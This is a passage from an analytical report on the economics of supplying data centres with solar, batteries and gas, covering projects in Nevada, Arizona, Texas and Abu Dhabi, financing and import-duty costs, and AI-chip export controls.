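Fully off-grid projects in the American Southwest are still small or at an early stage. pv magazine's *Off-grid and on-site* (2026) describes a system under development in Tonopah, Nevada, where solar panels and batteries will run a cryptocurrency-mining data centre entirely off-grid. Reinhardt suggested starting with this kind of customer.

Larger proposals in Arizona usually combine several power sources. Near Eloy, between Phoenix and Tucson, the developer Vermaland plans a $33 billion campus with solar, gas, batteries and a grid connection, according to CommercialSearch's *$33B Data Center Park Eyed in Arizona*. Near Holbrook, Go Solar Energy has proposed a complex with power generation and long-duration storage. Its chief executive told White, in *Massive data center and energy complex coming to Holbrook*, that he spent almost a decade narrowing down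 about 30 locations. That is far longer than the two years Newkirk and colleagues allow for building a site.

| Site | Solar or wind, and batteries | Computers | Other power | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparks, Nevada | 12 MW, 63 MWh | Growing to 20 MW | Grid | Running since June 2025 |
| Al Dhafra, Abu Dhabi | 5.2 GW, 19 GWh | None contracted | Other plants on the grid | Due to start in 2027 |
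| Haskell County, Texas | 640 MW, 1.3 GWh | Google data centre | – | Solar plant due to start in June 2026, data centre under construction |
| Meitner, Texas | More than 1 GW including batteries | Up to 840 MW | On-site gas | Construction announced in June 2026 |

The dash means Intersect does not specify another source. At Ember's ratios of 6 kW of panels and 17 kWh of batteries per kilowatt of steady load, the panels at Haskell County could support a load of 107 MW and the batteries 76 MW, so a data centre of several hundred megawatts would need other power.

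### What large developers build

Google's Meitner site is the clearest example of a large AI company building a mixed supply. Intersect says clean energy will provide most of the site's power from the first day, with on-site gas providing a minority. The four buildings will need up to 840 MW, according to Industrial Info's *Google, Intersect Power Highlight Meitner Energy Center in Texas*. One gigawatt of wind and solar at an average capacity factor of 40% would supply less than half of that, so Google will need considerably more than 1 GW to get most of its power from clean energy if all four buildings run near full load. It will need less on the first day, when fewer chips are running.

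Most large developers keep their solar panels and their computers in separate places. The largest cloud companies signed contracts for more than 40 GW of solar power in 2025, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026). At a capacity factor of 25%, that capacity would produce an average of 10 GW. Google is also backing a project in Arkansas, due by 2029, with 2.5 GW of generation and 2.9 GWh of batteries (Johnson, 2026, *Google inks deal for massive Arkansas solar and storage project*). The batteries could replace the project's full output for just over an hour. An off-grid site would need far more storage, but this project feeds the regional grid, which has other power plants to supply electricity at night.

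Developers who build power on site mainly choose gas. By October 2026 they had announced more than 100 gas plants at American data centres, totalling over 115 GW, according to Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026). Only 4.9 GW was operating and another 15.8 GW was under construction, so more than four-fifths of the planned capacity may still change or never be built.

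An analyst at BloombergNEF told Newsroom America that speed is the main reason for building power plants on site. In Virginia, the local utility told Vantage Data Centers that it could not connect the company's data centre for many years. Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* says Vantage brought in eight gas turbines, which have supplied all of the site's power since September 2025. Some residents a few hundred feet away compare the noise to jet engines. E&E News' *Data centers increasingly turn to off-grid gas* describes developers using truck-mounted generators and turbines designed for aircraft or ships.

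These cases help explain why more developers have not chosen solar, even though it takes only two years to build. A company that can find mobile turbines doesn't need to wait four years for a gas plant, and the turbines take up only a few acres.

SpaceX chose gas and batteries for a planned chip factory and computing site in Grimes County, Texas. Access to equipment explains this choice better than concerns about power quality do, because Elon Musk bought a supplier of mobile turbines earlier in 2026. Facilities Dive quotes a report that solar power suits chip manufacturing poorly because inverters distort the current, and tiny voltage changes can ruin a batch of chips. That argument is weak because the batteries SpaceX chose also use inverters.

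When a company connects to the grid, the utility carries most of the construction, operating and reliability risks, an advantage that doesn't appear in the grid's price and that lets the company concentrate on computing. A company that builds its own plant takes on those risks itself, as S&P Global points out.

Demand for clean power may be recovering. Renewable energy developers told Allsup (2026), in *Building clean power for data centers in a gas-obsessed market*, that the market was slowly starting to turn back towards them. BloombergNEF's *US Clean Power Rises With Data Centers* (2026) forecasts record additions of clean power in the United States, partly because of data centres. According to Fierce Network, the International Energy Agency forecasts that solar generation for American data centres will rise from about 20 million MWh in 2025 to just under 100 million in 2035, but that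 gas will still supply far more.

### Comparing sunny countries

For a developer choosing between countries, cheap finance and low import duties matter more for the computers than for the power supply. The table uses $6,382 per steady kilowatt for panels and batteries, based on the world average prices given earlier, and Forethought's figure of $25,600 for computers.

| Change | Added cost of power, per MWh | Added cost of computers, per MWh used |
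|---|---|---|
| Interest at 12% instead of 7% | $30 | $101 |
| A 10% import duty on the equipment | $7 | $73 |

At 12% interest and world prices, firm solar costs about $100 per MWh, still less than the $132 calculated earlier for an American buyer at 7%. But if the owner also has to finance the chips at 12%, the extra financing cost is more than three times that saving. A large foreign cloud company could avoid this by borrowing for the chips at home. A local company in a country with high interest rates probably couldn't, however sunny the country. A government that wants data centres would help them more by removing a 10% duty on servers than by supplying panels and batteries at half price, which would save only $35 per MWh.

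The United Arab Emirates has an advantage in financing and equipment costs. The capital cost of the Al Dhafra plant is $56 per MWh at 5% interest over 20 years, compared with $82 at 10%. Masdar can also buy Chinese batteries without paying American tariffs. However, MEED reports that war has raised construction costs in the Gulf.

Access to chips could limit computing in the Emirates more than power does. American companies need a licence to export advanced AI chips there. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised the Emirati company G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s. At 2 kW each, those would use 70 MW, or 7% of Al Dhafra's planned output. Later licences could allow more, but a developer should secure the chips before committing to a gigawatt of panels. Firm solar is even cheaper in Inner Mongolia, at McKinsey's figure of $50 per MWh, but American export controls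 also restrict which chips Chinese data centres can buy.

Batteries and panels cost more in the American Southwest, but data centres there can buy Nvidia's best chips without an export licence. Firm solar there costs $132 per MWh, $62 more than the $70 that Dardour and colleagues calculate for Al Dhafra. Reliable access to chips is easily worth the difference, which for an H100 is about 8 cents an hour, or 3% of its rental price in October.

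A poor public grid makes a private solar supply more attractive, because the alternative is an unreliable connection or expensive diesel, but it also removes the cheap backup that Crusoe has in Nevada. In Abuja, where Ember's system meets the full load in 92% of hours, the owner would have to cover the remaining 700 or so hours a year with generators, extra panels and batteries, or slower computing. Supplying 8% of the energy with diesel at $300 per MWh would add about $24 per MWh, plus about $9 for the generators. That is less than a 10% duty on servers would add, so a weak grid alone shouldn't rule out a sunny country.
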